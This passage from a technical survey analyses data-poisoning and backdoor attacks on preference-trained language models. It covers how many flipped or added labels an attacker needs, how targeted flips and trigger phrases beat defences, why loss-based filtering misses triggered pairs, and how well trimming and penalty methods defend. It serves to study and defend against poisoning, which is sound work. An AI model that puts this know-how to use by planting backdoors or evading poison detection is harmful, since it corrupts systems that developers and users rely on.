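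However, the weighting reduces the evidence that the data provide about rare directions. Ye and colleagues also state a bound that depends only on the optimal policy's coverage and replaces 1/C with a weighted coverage coefficient. For the one-feature example with recorded rewards, a rough calculation gives an unweighted coefficient of at most about 2, but a weighted one of order 1/√ε. Multiplying the weighted coefficient by ζ/n = ε gives √ε again. The bound is linear in ζ/n only while the weighted coefficient stays fixed, and that coefficient can grow as the poisoned share shrinks.

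Ye and colleagues tested the weights on three simulated robots, corrupting either the rewards or the transitions, at random or adversarially, and training groups of ten neural networks. The weights roughly doubled the method's average return over all twelve settings, from 1,084 to 2,213. Results varied widely between runs. In one setting with adversarially corrupted rewards, the weighted method averaged 1,017 with a standard deviation of 504. Ye and colleagues tuned the parameter a, since the true corruption level is unknown in practice. Tuning requires a trustworthy way to compare the resulting policies, such as a simulator, and a poisoned dataset doesn't provide one.

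The first obstacle for comparisons is defining ζ. Nika and colleagues point out that a measure based on reward plus next value is not well defined when the data contain only preferences. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the comparison setting because it applies uncertainty weights to maximum likelihood instead of least squares, though it does so to learn transitions when the rewards are known. It measures corruption as the largest relative change in the probability of any possible outcome, summed over the data. Its offline guarantee is linear in this total divided by the number of trajectories, again under uniform coverage.

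Applied to labels, such a measure would assign 1.7 to reversing a 73% preference and 18 to reversing a 95% preference. A fixed limit on the total would therefore allow far fewer reversals of strong preferences than of weak ones, but an attacker who controls a share ε of the labels can flip either kind just as easily.

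## How the geometry of the data changes the number of labels an attacker must flip

The guarantees so far limit the damage an attacker can do with a fixed budget. We can also ask how many labels an attacker would have to flip to cause a given amount of damage. For DPO with log-linear policies, that number depends on how strongly the honest labels counteract the change and how much the flips push in the same direction, both of which depend on the feature differences.

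### What one flip does to training

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derive the fixed gradient shift on which the trimming defence for DPO relies. Let t = oβ(θ − θ_ref)·x, which is positive when the model agrees with the label. The comparison contributes −oβσ(−t)x to the gradient of the loss before the flip and oβσ(t)x after it. Since σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, the change is

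oβx.

If the model assigns the honest label a probability near 1, that label contributes almost nothing to the gradient, and the false label that replaces it contributes almost the full βx. These contributions are swapped if the probability is near 0.

Training ends where the gradient is zero. To make it end at chosen weights θ†, an attacker's flips must cancel the clean data's gradient at θ†. The length of that gradient is the required shift. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so each flip changes the gradient by at most 2β, and the attacker needs at least (required shift)/(2β) flips.

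In an earlier example, 100 of 10,000 comparisons tested a feature with a true weight of 1. With β = 1 and reference weights of zero, DPO is the same logistic regression. At a weight of −1, the clean data have a gradient of 100 × (0.731 − 0.269) = 46.2. Each flip reduces this by 1, so about 46 flips reverse the preference. If 5,000 comparisons test the feature, reversing it takes about 2,311 flips.

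Coverage therefore enters through the required shift. Moving the weights a distance Δ from where clean training would end requires a shift of at least

β²cξNΔ,

where ξ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ and c the smallest value of p(1 − p) along the way. For the 100 comparisons this gives 39, not far below the actual 46. The minimum number of flips thus grows in proportion to both the size of the dataset and its smallest eigenvalue.

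### When flips point in different directions

Flips whose feature differences are parallel add up fully, while perpendicular ones combine less efficiently. Mutual coherence measures how close the data come to the parallel case:

μ = the largest value of |xᵢ·xⱼ| / (|xᵢ||xⱼ|) over all pairs of different comparisons i and j.

It is 1 if any two feature differences lie along the same line and 0 if all of them are perpendicular.

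The squared length of a sum of K shifts consists of K squared lengths and K(K − 1) cross terms. If no shift is longer than B, each squared length is at most B² and each cross term at most μB². Yang and colleagues turn this into a certificate. If

(required shift − e)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)),

then no set of K flips can bring the gradient at the target within e of zero. The table applies the certificate to shifts of length 1, a required shift of 10 and e = 0. The coherence values in the middle rows come from the paper's experiments, although the real feature differences there vary in length.

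| Dataset | Coherence | Fewest flips the certificate allows |
|---|---|---|
| All differences align | 1 | 10 |
| 401 random pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a set of Reddit comparisons | 0.807 | 12 |
| 401 SHP pairs selected for low coherence | 0.263 | 19 |
| 200 synthetic pairs with 200 features | 0.197 | 21 |
| All differences are perpendicular | 0 | 100 |

A certificate can only rule attacks out. If it does not rule out an attack with 21 flips, there may still be no 21 labels in the dataset that would reach the target when flipped. A certificate also covers only a single target, and another harmful policy may need a much smaller shift.

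The comparisons in a large dataset cannot all be perpendicular to each other, because at most d vectors can be perpendicular in d dimensions. A bound that Lloyd Welch published in 1974 implies that the coherence μ is at least about 1/√d when comparisons greatly outnumber features, which is 0.05 for 384 features and 0.016 for 4,096. For large required shifts, low coherence multiplies the minimum number of flips by at most about 1/√μ, which is 4.4 for 384 features and 8 for 4,096.

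Yang and colleagues' other certificate is more useful at scale. It bounds the gradient shift from K flips by β√(KNλ_max), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of Σ. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons whose differences have length 1 and cover 100 features perfectly evenly, with β = 1 and a required shift of 500. Based on lengths alone, the attacker needs at least 500 flips. The coherence certificate raises this minimum to about 1,580 at best, and the eigenvalue certificate raises it to 2,500. If all the differences were aligned, 500 flips would be enough.

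These certificates are exact only for log-linear policies. For a neural network, the shift from a flip is β times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, which changes during training. One can still compute the shifts at a chosen set of weights and show that training cannot stop there. But many different weights can produce nearly the same behaviour, so ruling out one set gives little protection. In RLHF, a flip causes the same fixed shift for the reward model if the reward is linear, but the effect on the final policy then depends on the second stage of training.

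### Coherence and coverage can disagree

When a second annotator judges a pair that is already in the dataset, the new judgement adds evidence and makes the corresponding weight harder to move. But the dataset now contains two identical feature differences, so its coherence rises to 1 and the coherence certificate falls back to the simple count of lengths. In the dataset of 10,000 comparisons, raising the number that test the second feature from 100 to 5,000 multiplied the number of labels an attacker must flip by 50, although the coherence was 1 throughout.

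The opposite error, where low coherence makes a dataset look safer than it is, is more dangerous. For example, a dataset might have 100 comparisons, one for each of 100 features, whose differences are perpendicular and have length 1. Their coherence is zero, and by the table an attacker who needs a shift of 10 must flip all 100 labels. But an attacker who wants to reverse the preference on just one feature needs to flip only one label, because the dataset has only one label about that feature and the required shift is therefore at most 1.

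Coherence is also fragile because it depends only on the most similar pair of differences, out of possibly billions of pairs. A single near-duplicate makes it useless as a summary of a large preference dataset. The eigenvalues of Σ barely change when a developer adds one comparison to 100,000, so they are a better guide for deciding which comparisons to collect. The smallest eigenvalue limits how easily the weights move, and the largest limits how well flips can combine.

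### Low coherence makes the flips easier to find

An attacker also has to work out which labels to flip. Finding the smallest set that reaches a target is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every dataset. Low coherence removes part of this obstacle, because each feature difference leaves a distinctive trace in the required shift. Yang and colleagues prove that if some set of K flips reaches the target exactly and all shifts are equally long, a fast search identifies that set whenever

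μ < 1/(2K − 1).

Diverse comparison data can raise the number of labels an attacker must flip, but it can also make a feasible attack easier to compute. In tests on 401 SHP pairs with ten planted flips, the search recovered more of the flips from the low-coherence selection than from the random one.

This opposing effect is probably small for large datasets. At a coherence of 0.197, the guarantee covers at most three flips. Covering 1,000 flips would require a coherence below 0.0005, and by Welch's bound that would take about four million features if there are far more comparisons than features. The search often works outside the guaranteed range, and on the synthetic data its success declined only gradually beyond three flips. High coherence is also a poor defence because an attacker does not need to find one particular set of labels. In the SHP tests, the trained policies changed little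 even when the search chose many wrong labels. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small training sets, in which different flips can have similar effects.

The tests also don't show how many flips a harmful goal would require. The researchers chose the flips first and then defined the target as the policy those flips would produce, so a few flips were guaranteed to be enough to reach it.

### Bounds for an attacker who adds comparisons

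In their paper on policy teaching, Nika and colleagues study an attacker who adds false comparisons to a clean dataset instead of flipping labels. They assume the attacker can write a pair of responses with any feature difference. This is hard to do for a language model, because the attacker must find text that the network maps to a chosen point in its feature space.

For RLHF with a linear reward, Yang and colleagues calculate how many added comparisons are enough to produce given target weights. With a single decision, N clean comparisons, target weights of length 1 and negligible regularisation, about 7.2N are enough. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the smallest number needed, so fewer might be enough. It therefore doesn't establish their attack paper's claim that an attacker needs to add a number of comparisons proportional to the size of the original dataset.

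In the earlier example, suppose judges are indifferent to the first feature and 100 of the 10,000 comparisons test the second. The general bound is about 72,000 added comparisons, but 166 are enough. At the target weight of −1, the clean data have a gradient of 46.2, and each added comparison can offset up to 0.28 of it. An added comparison has less effect than a flip here because its gradient shrinks as the model fits it and because the honest labels remain in the data.

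Reading these upper bounds as measures of resistance would also wrongly suggest that poor coverage makes an attack much harder. Nika and colleagues' bound for regularised RLHF contains a term proportional to N/λ⁴, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the clean difference covariance. Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this term by 10,000 because the proof loses precision when coverage is poor.

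For DPO, they do prove a lower bound. If the loss includes a penalty of (λ_reg/2)|θ − θ_ref|², the attacker must add at least roughly

(λ_reg/0.28) · (D − tolerance)² − N

comparisons, where D is the distance from the reference weights to the target. The first term is the number of comparisons that would be needed if the dataset were empty, and Nika and colleagues show that this number is exact in that case. Subtracting N amounts to assuming that every clean comparison already helps the attacker, when most of them probably do the opposite.

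The bound is therefore uninformative for large datasets. With λ_reg = 1, no tolerance and 100,000 clean comparisons, it exceeds zero only if the target is more than 167 from the reference weights. With D = 10, it is positive only for datasets of fewer than about 360 comparisons. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but do not consider it restrictive, since harmful policies tend to differ greatly from the reference. However, the distance required for a positive bound grows with √N, and collecting more data does not move a harmful policy further from the reference.

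This weakness also affects their comparison of the two training methods. They conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the target policy moves away from the reference policy. They divide the DPO lower bound by the RLHF upper bound, so the argument is persuasive only when the clean dataset is small or the target is very far from the reference policy.

The gradient argument gives a lower bound that holds for any dataset size N. One added comparison changes the DPO gradient by at most 2β, just as one flip does, so the attacker must add at least (required shift)/(2β) comparisons. In the example this bound is 24, well below the actual 166. Because the required shift is at least β²cξNΔ, the guaranteed minimum number of added comparisons grows linearly with N as long as coverage stays the same. If new comparisons add nothing in the least-covered direction, ξ falls as N rises,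 and the guaranteed minimum does not change.

### Removing the pairs with the longest differences

The fixed shift is also the basis of the trimming defence described earlier. Yang and colleagues call it Trim-K in their October 2026 paper on robust DPO, since it removes the K pairs with the longest feature differences. A gentler version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps all pairs but gives the pair with the r-th longest difference a weight of

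exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ) for r ≤ K,

and all other pairs a weight of 1. A small τ makes it behave like Trim-K, and a large τ like ordinary DPO.

The bound for Trim-K is the sum of the bias from discarding honest pairs and the effect of the surviving flips, divided by β²cλ, where λ is again the smallest eigenvalue of the retained pairs' covariance. The pairs with the longest differences do the most damage when flipped, but they also contribute the most to the covariance, so removing them can make λ much smaller and loosen the bound.

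The closed form of the bound does not show that trimming helps. Let s be the sum of β|x| over the K removed pairs and δ the largest value of β|x| among the retained ones. The closed form limits the error in the gradient to

(Kδ + s)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

For ordinary DPO without any defence, the same reasoning gives a bound of s/N. If all differences are equally long and K is 1% of the data, the bound for Trim-K is about three times as large. Trimming can still do better in practice, because the actual bias from discarding honest pairs is often much smaller than its worst case. But that bias depends on the clean labels, so a developer cannot measure it. Yang and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't rank the methods.

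The experiments also include versions with a quadratic penalty for moving away from the reference weights. The penalty adds the same curvature in every direction, as extra comparisons spread evenly across all directions would, but it always favours the reference policy. In these experiments β is 1 and there are 384 features, so the data's own curvature averages at most 0.0026 per direction. The penalty adds 0.001, which may well exceed the data's curvature in thinly covered directions.

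### Where trimming helps and where it hurts

The main experiments train log-linear policies on 160,000 SHP comparisons and flip 30% of the labels, which Yang and colleagues describe as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They measure each policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learns from clean labels, averaged over 5,000 held-out prompts with 100 candidate responses each. Lower values are better, and zero means that the attack and the defence together left the policy unchanged.

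The attacker flips labels at random, concentrates the flips on the longest differences, or targets a policy on the opposite side of the reference policy from the clean policy.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips on the longest differences | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
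| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| DPO corrected for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Wasserstein-robust DPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K works best when the attacker flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. The remaining error of 0.018 then comes entirely from having less data, and Trim-K has the same error when it discards those 48,000 pairs from a clean dataset. Soft-Trim-K's error on the clean dataset is only 0.007. The zeros in the table apply only if the developer knows there is no attack and therefore sets K to zero.

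Against targeted flips, both versions without a penalty do worse than ordinary DPO. Trimming removes the 48,000 pairs with the longest differences, but only 42% of the flipped pairs are among them. Trimming thus lowers the poisoned share only from 30% to about 25%, and it discards almost 28,000 informative, unflipped comparisons. This fits the bound, which depends on the covariance of the retained pairs, although Yang and colleagues do not report that covariance's smallest eigenvalue.

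The theorem's bound is too loose to predict such results. Even if every difference had the maximum length of 2 and the retained pairs covered all 384 features evenly, the closed-form bound on how far the weights move would be about 790 at this poisoned share. The targeted attack moved them by 32.3 with Trim-K and 30.7 with ordinary DPO.

Most of the improvement from combining Trim-K with the penalty comes from the penalty. Adding the penalty to ordinary DPO lowers the divergence caused by targeted flips from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming lowers it by a further 9.3%, to 0.118. But with clean labels, the penalty causes a divergence of 0.069, more than randomly flipping 30% of the labels causes in ordinary DPO.

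The correction for random flips, one of the comparison methods, has the lowest error when flips are random and the highest when they are targeted, because it assumes that each label is equally likely to be false. Wasserstein-robust DPO, another comparison method, guards against shifts in the data distribution and has the lowest error under targeted flips, at 0.103. But its error is already 0.096 without an attack, so it is stable largely because its policy is far from the clean policy in every case. The random-flip figures are averages over ten runs, while the figures for each of the other attacks come from one fixed set of flips.

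Yang and colleagues also varied the share of labels the attacker flipped on SHP, on HH-RLHF (human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness) and on UltraFeedback-Binarized, whose preferences come from AI ratings. At 20% to 30%, the penalised versions of Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K stayed closer to the clean policy than ordinary DPO did. At smaller shares, the bias from the penalty and the discarded data could outweigh the damage from the attack. If a developer expects about 1% of labels to be false, these defences could therefore do more harm than the poisoning.

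## What experiments on language models show

Nobody appears to have tested directly how coverage affects a poisoned language model. Such a test would hold the number of comparisons and the poisoned share fixed, vary how the paired responses differ, and measure how much damage the same attack does. Existing experiments instead vary whether the false labels share a trigger, which labels the attacker flips, or how much clean data accompanies them. They provide only indirect evidence about coverage, though some of it is informative.

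### A trigger is a direction that no honest comparison covers

In a backdoor attack on preference data, the attacker adds a trigger phrase to the prompts in some comparisons and reverses the labels on those comparisons. The trained model behaves normally unless the prompt contains the phrase.

Like a prompt's topic, the trigger by itself cancels from the feature difference x, so the attack must use a feature that combines the trigger with a behaviour, such as "harmful answer to a prompt with the trigger". That feature is zero in every clean comparison, so only poisoned comparisons provide labels for it, and all of those labels are false. The effective poisoning rate ε/p is therefore 1, however small ε is.

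Suppose judges give harmfulness a weight of −2, so that a harmful answer wins 12% of its comparisons with a harmless one. An attacker adds 200 comparisons in which the prompt contains the trigger and the harmful answer wins. The clean comparisons determine the weight on harmfulness, so the model can fit the false labels only through the feature that combines harmfulness with the trigger. With a mild penalty of θ²/2 on each weight, this feature gets a weight of about 5.6, and the model predicts that the harmful answer wins 97% of triggered comparisons. The result is the same with ten thousand clean comparisons as with ten million. About 260 honest comparisons containing the trigger would cancel the attack, but the developer would have to know the trigger to collect them.

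The guarantees in the earlier sections do not exclude this outcome. The suboptimality gap is an average over ordinary prompts, where the trigger almost never appears, so a policy can have a gap near zero and still contain a working backdoor. Bukharin and colleagues' bound also applies to an average, one that weights reward errors by the data's covariance, so errors in directions the data barely contain add little to it. Tests on clean data can miss an attack for the same reason. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), which planted favourable or unfavourable mentions of a chosen entity, the poisoned reward models were about as accurate on clean comparisons as the unpoisoned one.

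### Memorization capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves a formal version of this intuition for classifiers. The paper defines memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of inputs, all absent from ordinary data, that a classifier can label arbitrarily while still labelling ordinary data correctly. If the capacity is at least one for the inputs that a trigger can produce, a backdoor attack succeeds. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the complexity of the classifiers and the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the number of clean examples. If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet the paper's definition of success, which requires a classifier that fits every clean and poisoned example.

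If ordinary data occupy s of d dimensions, the capacity of linear classifiers is at least d − s. A model with 4,096 features and data in only 50 directions can therefore hold at least 4,046 backdoors at once. When d is large enough compared with s, the attacker doesn't need to know which directions are unused, because a random one will probably work. But if the data fill a region of the whole space, the capacity of linear classifiers through the origin is zero. A linear reward model is such a classifier because it predicts the winner from the sign of θ·x, so full coverage rules out a perfect backdoor.

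Full coverage does not protect more flexible models. Manoj and Blum consider classifiers on the interval from 0 to 1 that can switch labels up to d times, when the true labels switch only s times. Even if the data are spread evenly over the interval, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. Each spare pair of switches can isolate a spot so small that ordinary data never land in it. A classifier that is allowed 100 switches and needs four can isolate 48 such spots. Neural networks are much closer to this case than to the linear one.

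The theorem's assumptions limit what it implies for preference learning. It assumes that the true labels contain no noise, but InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another in more than a quarter of comparisons. It also allows the learner to pick any classifier that makes the fewest training errors. Manoj and Blum show that this second assumption matters. If the trigger changes the input by no more than the classifier's margin, and the learner caps the length of the weights accordingly, no classifier within that cap can fit a sufficiently contaminated dataset, so the failure to fit reveals the attack. Real training also favours some fits over others, and experiments with triggers show that this can change the outcome.

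### How many poisoned comparisons a backdoor needs

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, planted backdoors by poisoning 0.5% of the data. They used DPO to train Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on 42,537 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, so 0.5% is about 212 pairs. In each poisoned pair, they added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels. They contrast the 0.5% figure with a threshold of about 4% that Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr had reported for RLHF with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm usually used in RLHF's second stage.

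Most of this difference seems to come from how the attacker chose the pairs. The table gives GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, from 1 to 5, for Llama 2 after five passes through the data.

| Poisoned share | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

An attacker who chose pairs at random also had to poison 4% to 5% of them to succeed against DPO. Poisoning 0.5% was enough only if the attacker first trained a model on clean data and then poisoned the pairs with the largest predicted reward difference. These pairs mostly differed between models. Llama 2's had almost no overlap with those of Mistral or Gemma, which shared 22% of their top 0.5%. A similar selection had not helped against PPO, and Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's separate reward model makes it harder to attack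 efficiently.

Comparing their attacks with and without a trigger gives the best available hint about coverage in preference data. Without a trigger, flipping a selected 25% of labels had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. With a trigger, the shares were 0.5% for selected labels and 4% to 5% for random ones. The trigger reduced the necessary share by a factor of ten or more, as one would expect if honest comparisons counteract false labels only in the directions they cover. This is not a clean test, because an attacker who uses a trigger also edits prompts, and because making a model harmful everywhere is a larger change than making it harmful after one phrase.

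A lack of contrary evidence also makes poisoned pairs harder to detect. Pathmanathan and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest loss from a dataset with 5% poison, but most of the poisoned pairs remained. If no honest label contradicts the triggered pairs, a model can fit them with low loss, so they do not look like errors. Trimmed maximum likelihood also discards the comparisons with the highest loss, so it would probably miss them too. Removing the pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the selected poisoned pairs but few of the randomly chosen ones.

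The researchers did vary the diversity of the poisoned pairs. They spread the pairs over different clusters of prompts to cover more types of harm, but this did not make the attack stronger.

### Targeted and random flips

Attackers who cannot add a trigger can still choose which labels to flip. In an early experiment, reported in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Wang, Wu and colleagues tried to make LLaMA-7B produce longer answers after PPO training. Among pairs in which the shorter answer had won, they flipped the labels of those with the largest difference in length. The resulting model gave longer answers than a model trained on the original labels on 73.1% of test prompts, compared with 57.1% after random flips.

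In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used features inside a reward model to choose which labels to flip. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many interpretable features, and identified 32 features related to safety. From a training set of about 102,000 pairs, they flipped the labels of those in which these features most favoured the preferred response. The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on Llama 3.2 1B when 5% of the labels were false.

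| Flipped labels | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Largest reward difference | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Strongest safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Random flips should have little effect on accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward. Flipping 5% of labels at random reduces a 73% preference to 71% but does not reverse it. Targeted flips were far more efficient. Flipping 0.5% of labels (about 510), chosen by their safety features, cut safety accuracy to 83.1%.

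These results fit the idea that damage follows the directions of the flipped comparisons, since the flips aimed at safety left chat intact. The role of coverage is less clear. The training data came from safety datasets, so safety was probably well covered, yet it was still vulnerable. The data may have covered some safety directions thinly, or the selected pairs may have had large feature differences. Chat accuracy fell steeply after the reward-based flips, as one would expect if a safety dataset contains little evidence about ordinary chat. Settling this would require measuring the covariance of feature differences along both safety and chat features.

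Researchers have also tested training objectives designed to tolerate false labels. In 2024, Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with a DPO version of their correction method. It outperformed ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarisation, as judged by Claude 3, even without added false labels. They concluded that the original datasets probably contained some.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, compared newer objectives by flipping between 10% and 40% of the labels used to train Llama 3.2 1B on comparisons built from a dataset of emotional texts. They chose the flips at random or by the largest reward margin. Accuracy fell under every method as the poisoned share rose. A method that corrects for random flips did best when flips were random. When flips were chosen by margin, a competing method called Dr.DPO did well at low poisoned shares, and TPO did best at high ones. The best defence depended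 on how the attacker chose the labels, as in the trimming experiments of Yang and colleagues.

TPO adds a penalty of ρ times the predicted reward difference whenever the model agrees with the label. The loss is then lowest at a difference of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or 2.9 for ρ = 5%, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the difference grows. The penalty limits the model's confidence but does not supply missing evidence. If all the labels in a triggered direction are false, the penalised model still gives the harmful answer a 95% probability of winning, instead of nearly 100%. Jian and Yang's convergence theorem assumes uniform coverage, and its error bound grows as the smallest eigenvalue shrinks.

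### A share of the data or a number of examples?

In the theorems, the size of an attack is the poisoned share ε. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that for backdoors the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 such documents were enough, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. These documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents the attack did not work.

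Supervised fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The training data always contained as many clean refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, and none of the refused requests contained the trigger. The examples added to the clean data were harmless instructions, so they added no clean data in the direction under attack.

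A theory based on ε can accommodate this result if it also tracks coverage. Suppose K poisoned and M honest comparisons bear on some direction in a dataset of N. Then ε = K/N and p = (K + M)/N, so

ε/p = K/(K + M).

N cancels, so the number of poisoned comparisons determines the effective rate if new data add nothing to M. If M grows in proportion to N, the poisoned share of the dataset determines the rate instead. A theorem that holds the coverage ξ fixed as the dataset grows assumes this proportional growth, and a trigger violates that assumption. An attacker's small ε is therefore reassuring only if honest evidence in the vulnerable direction has grown along with the dataset.

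Regularisation also affects whether the number or the share of poisoned comparisons matters. In the example with 200 triggered comparisons, the penalty on the weights did not grow with the dataset. If the developer instead adds a penalty of 0.001 × θ²/2 to the average loss, the same 200 comparisons give the harmful answer an 82% chance with 10,000 clean comparisons, but leave it at 12% with ten million. With this penalty, the share matters even in an uncovered direction. The language models behaved more like the example with the fixed penalty. One likely reason is that a longer training run still uses each poisoned example the same number of times, and Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of consecutive gradient steps on poisoned data.

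Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with preference data, holding the number of poisoned comparisons fixed while the dataset grows. Pathmanathan and colleagues used only one dataset size, so their threshold of 0.5% could just as well be a fixed count of about 212 comparisons.

The share of poisoned data, ε, still matters for untargeted damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compared matched models pretrained on clean and poisoned data. The relative increase in the poisoned models' perplexity on clean text, a measure of prediction error, was roughly proportional to a power of ε. The exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

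Under a simple theory, that exponent would be 2, because poisoning would move the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and a smooth loss near its minimum rises with the square of that amount. Halder and colleagues obtain other exponents from a regression model in which each example tests one feature and extreme values are relatively common. If the probability of a value above t falls as t^(−4), the exponent is 0.67 when the number of features grows with the data and 1.5 when data are plentiful. Rare, extreme examples worsen the dependence on ε here, as they did in the theorems on reward estimation.

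### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Adding clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying how the kind of clean data affects poisoning, although it uses supervised fine-tuning instead of comparison data.

In one experiment, a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The poisoned share of the data had fallen from 100% to under 5%. Extra training steps do not explain the change, because training on the poisoned lists alone for equally long had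 no effect.

The pattern also appeared without a teacher model. The researchers trained a small image classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The classifier labelled 9.8% of patched test digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

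Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. In a small version, every example has a task feature of 3, and poisoned examples also have a trigger feature of 1. The target is 1 for poisoned examples and 0 for clean ones. With poisoned examples alone and a tiny penalty, the task gets a weight of 0.3 and the trigger only 0.1, because a larger feature needs a smaller weight to produce the same output. With many clean examples added, the task's weight falls to 0 and the trigger's rises to 1, because clean examples have the same task feature but a target of 0, so only the trigger can account for the difference.

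Adding clean data here also raises the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance from zero to about the fraction of examples that are poisoned. Coverage improves by that measure, but only the poisoned examples provide evidence that separates the trigger from the task. A developer who checks only the eigenvalues of a tampered dataset could therefore mistake a stronger backdoor for better protection.

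The effect was strongest when clean examples matched the poisoned ones in task and format but lacked the trigger. Unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect and weakened it when mixed in. Preference data could well behave the same way, since ordinary harmlessness comparisons closely resemble triggered ones, but this is untested. If preference data does behave this way, adding more varied comparisons without the trigger would not protect against poisoning, but adding correctly labelled comparisons that contain the trigger should.

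Later training on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors either. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors that were planted by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data and survived clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) studies how clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a dormant backdoor.

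### Where these models depart from the theorems

The theorems assume fixed features, but a language model's features change during training, which should weaken the protection that measured coverage offers. Training on poisoned data can create a new feature for the trigger, which a Σ computed beforehand would not include. Feature learning also creates some resistance to poisoning that is absent from the linear theory. In a linear model with a separate trigger feature and almost no penalty, a handful of unanimous false labels would be enough for the attack to succeed. The language models needed hundreds of poisoned examples, perhaps because they must first learn to represent the trigger.

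Standard training uses neither trimming nor pessimism, which should make coverage more important. The lack of trimming matters little when coverage is good and only labels are false. Without pessimism, however, a few false labels can create a reward in a direction that the data barely cover, and nothing stops the policy from optimising for it. Even a pessimistic method would help against a backdoor only if the model could identify a triggered response as poorly supported by the data.

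KL regularisation, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, should make coverage less important, because it favours the reference model's behaviour where the data provide no evidence. The penalty weakens as β falls. In RLHF, a false reward difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds of choosing the worse response by 1.6 when β = 1, but by about 150 when β = 0.1. Consistent with this, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that Llama 2 became more vulnerable to poisoning as β fell.

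In DPO, however, this protection largely disappears in an uncovered direction. If all the labels there are false and agree with each other, the loss keeps falling as the model moves further from the reference, whatever the value of β. The model stops moving away only when training ends or some other form of regularisation stops it. With 0.5% selected poison, Llama 2's harmfulness rating rose from 2.09 after two passes through the data to 3.42 after five.
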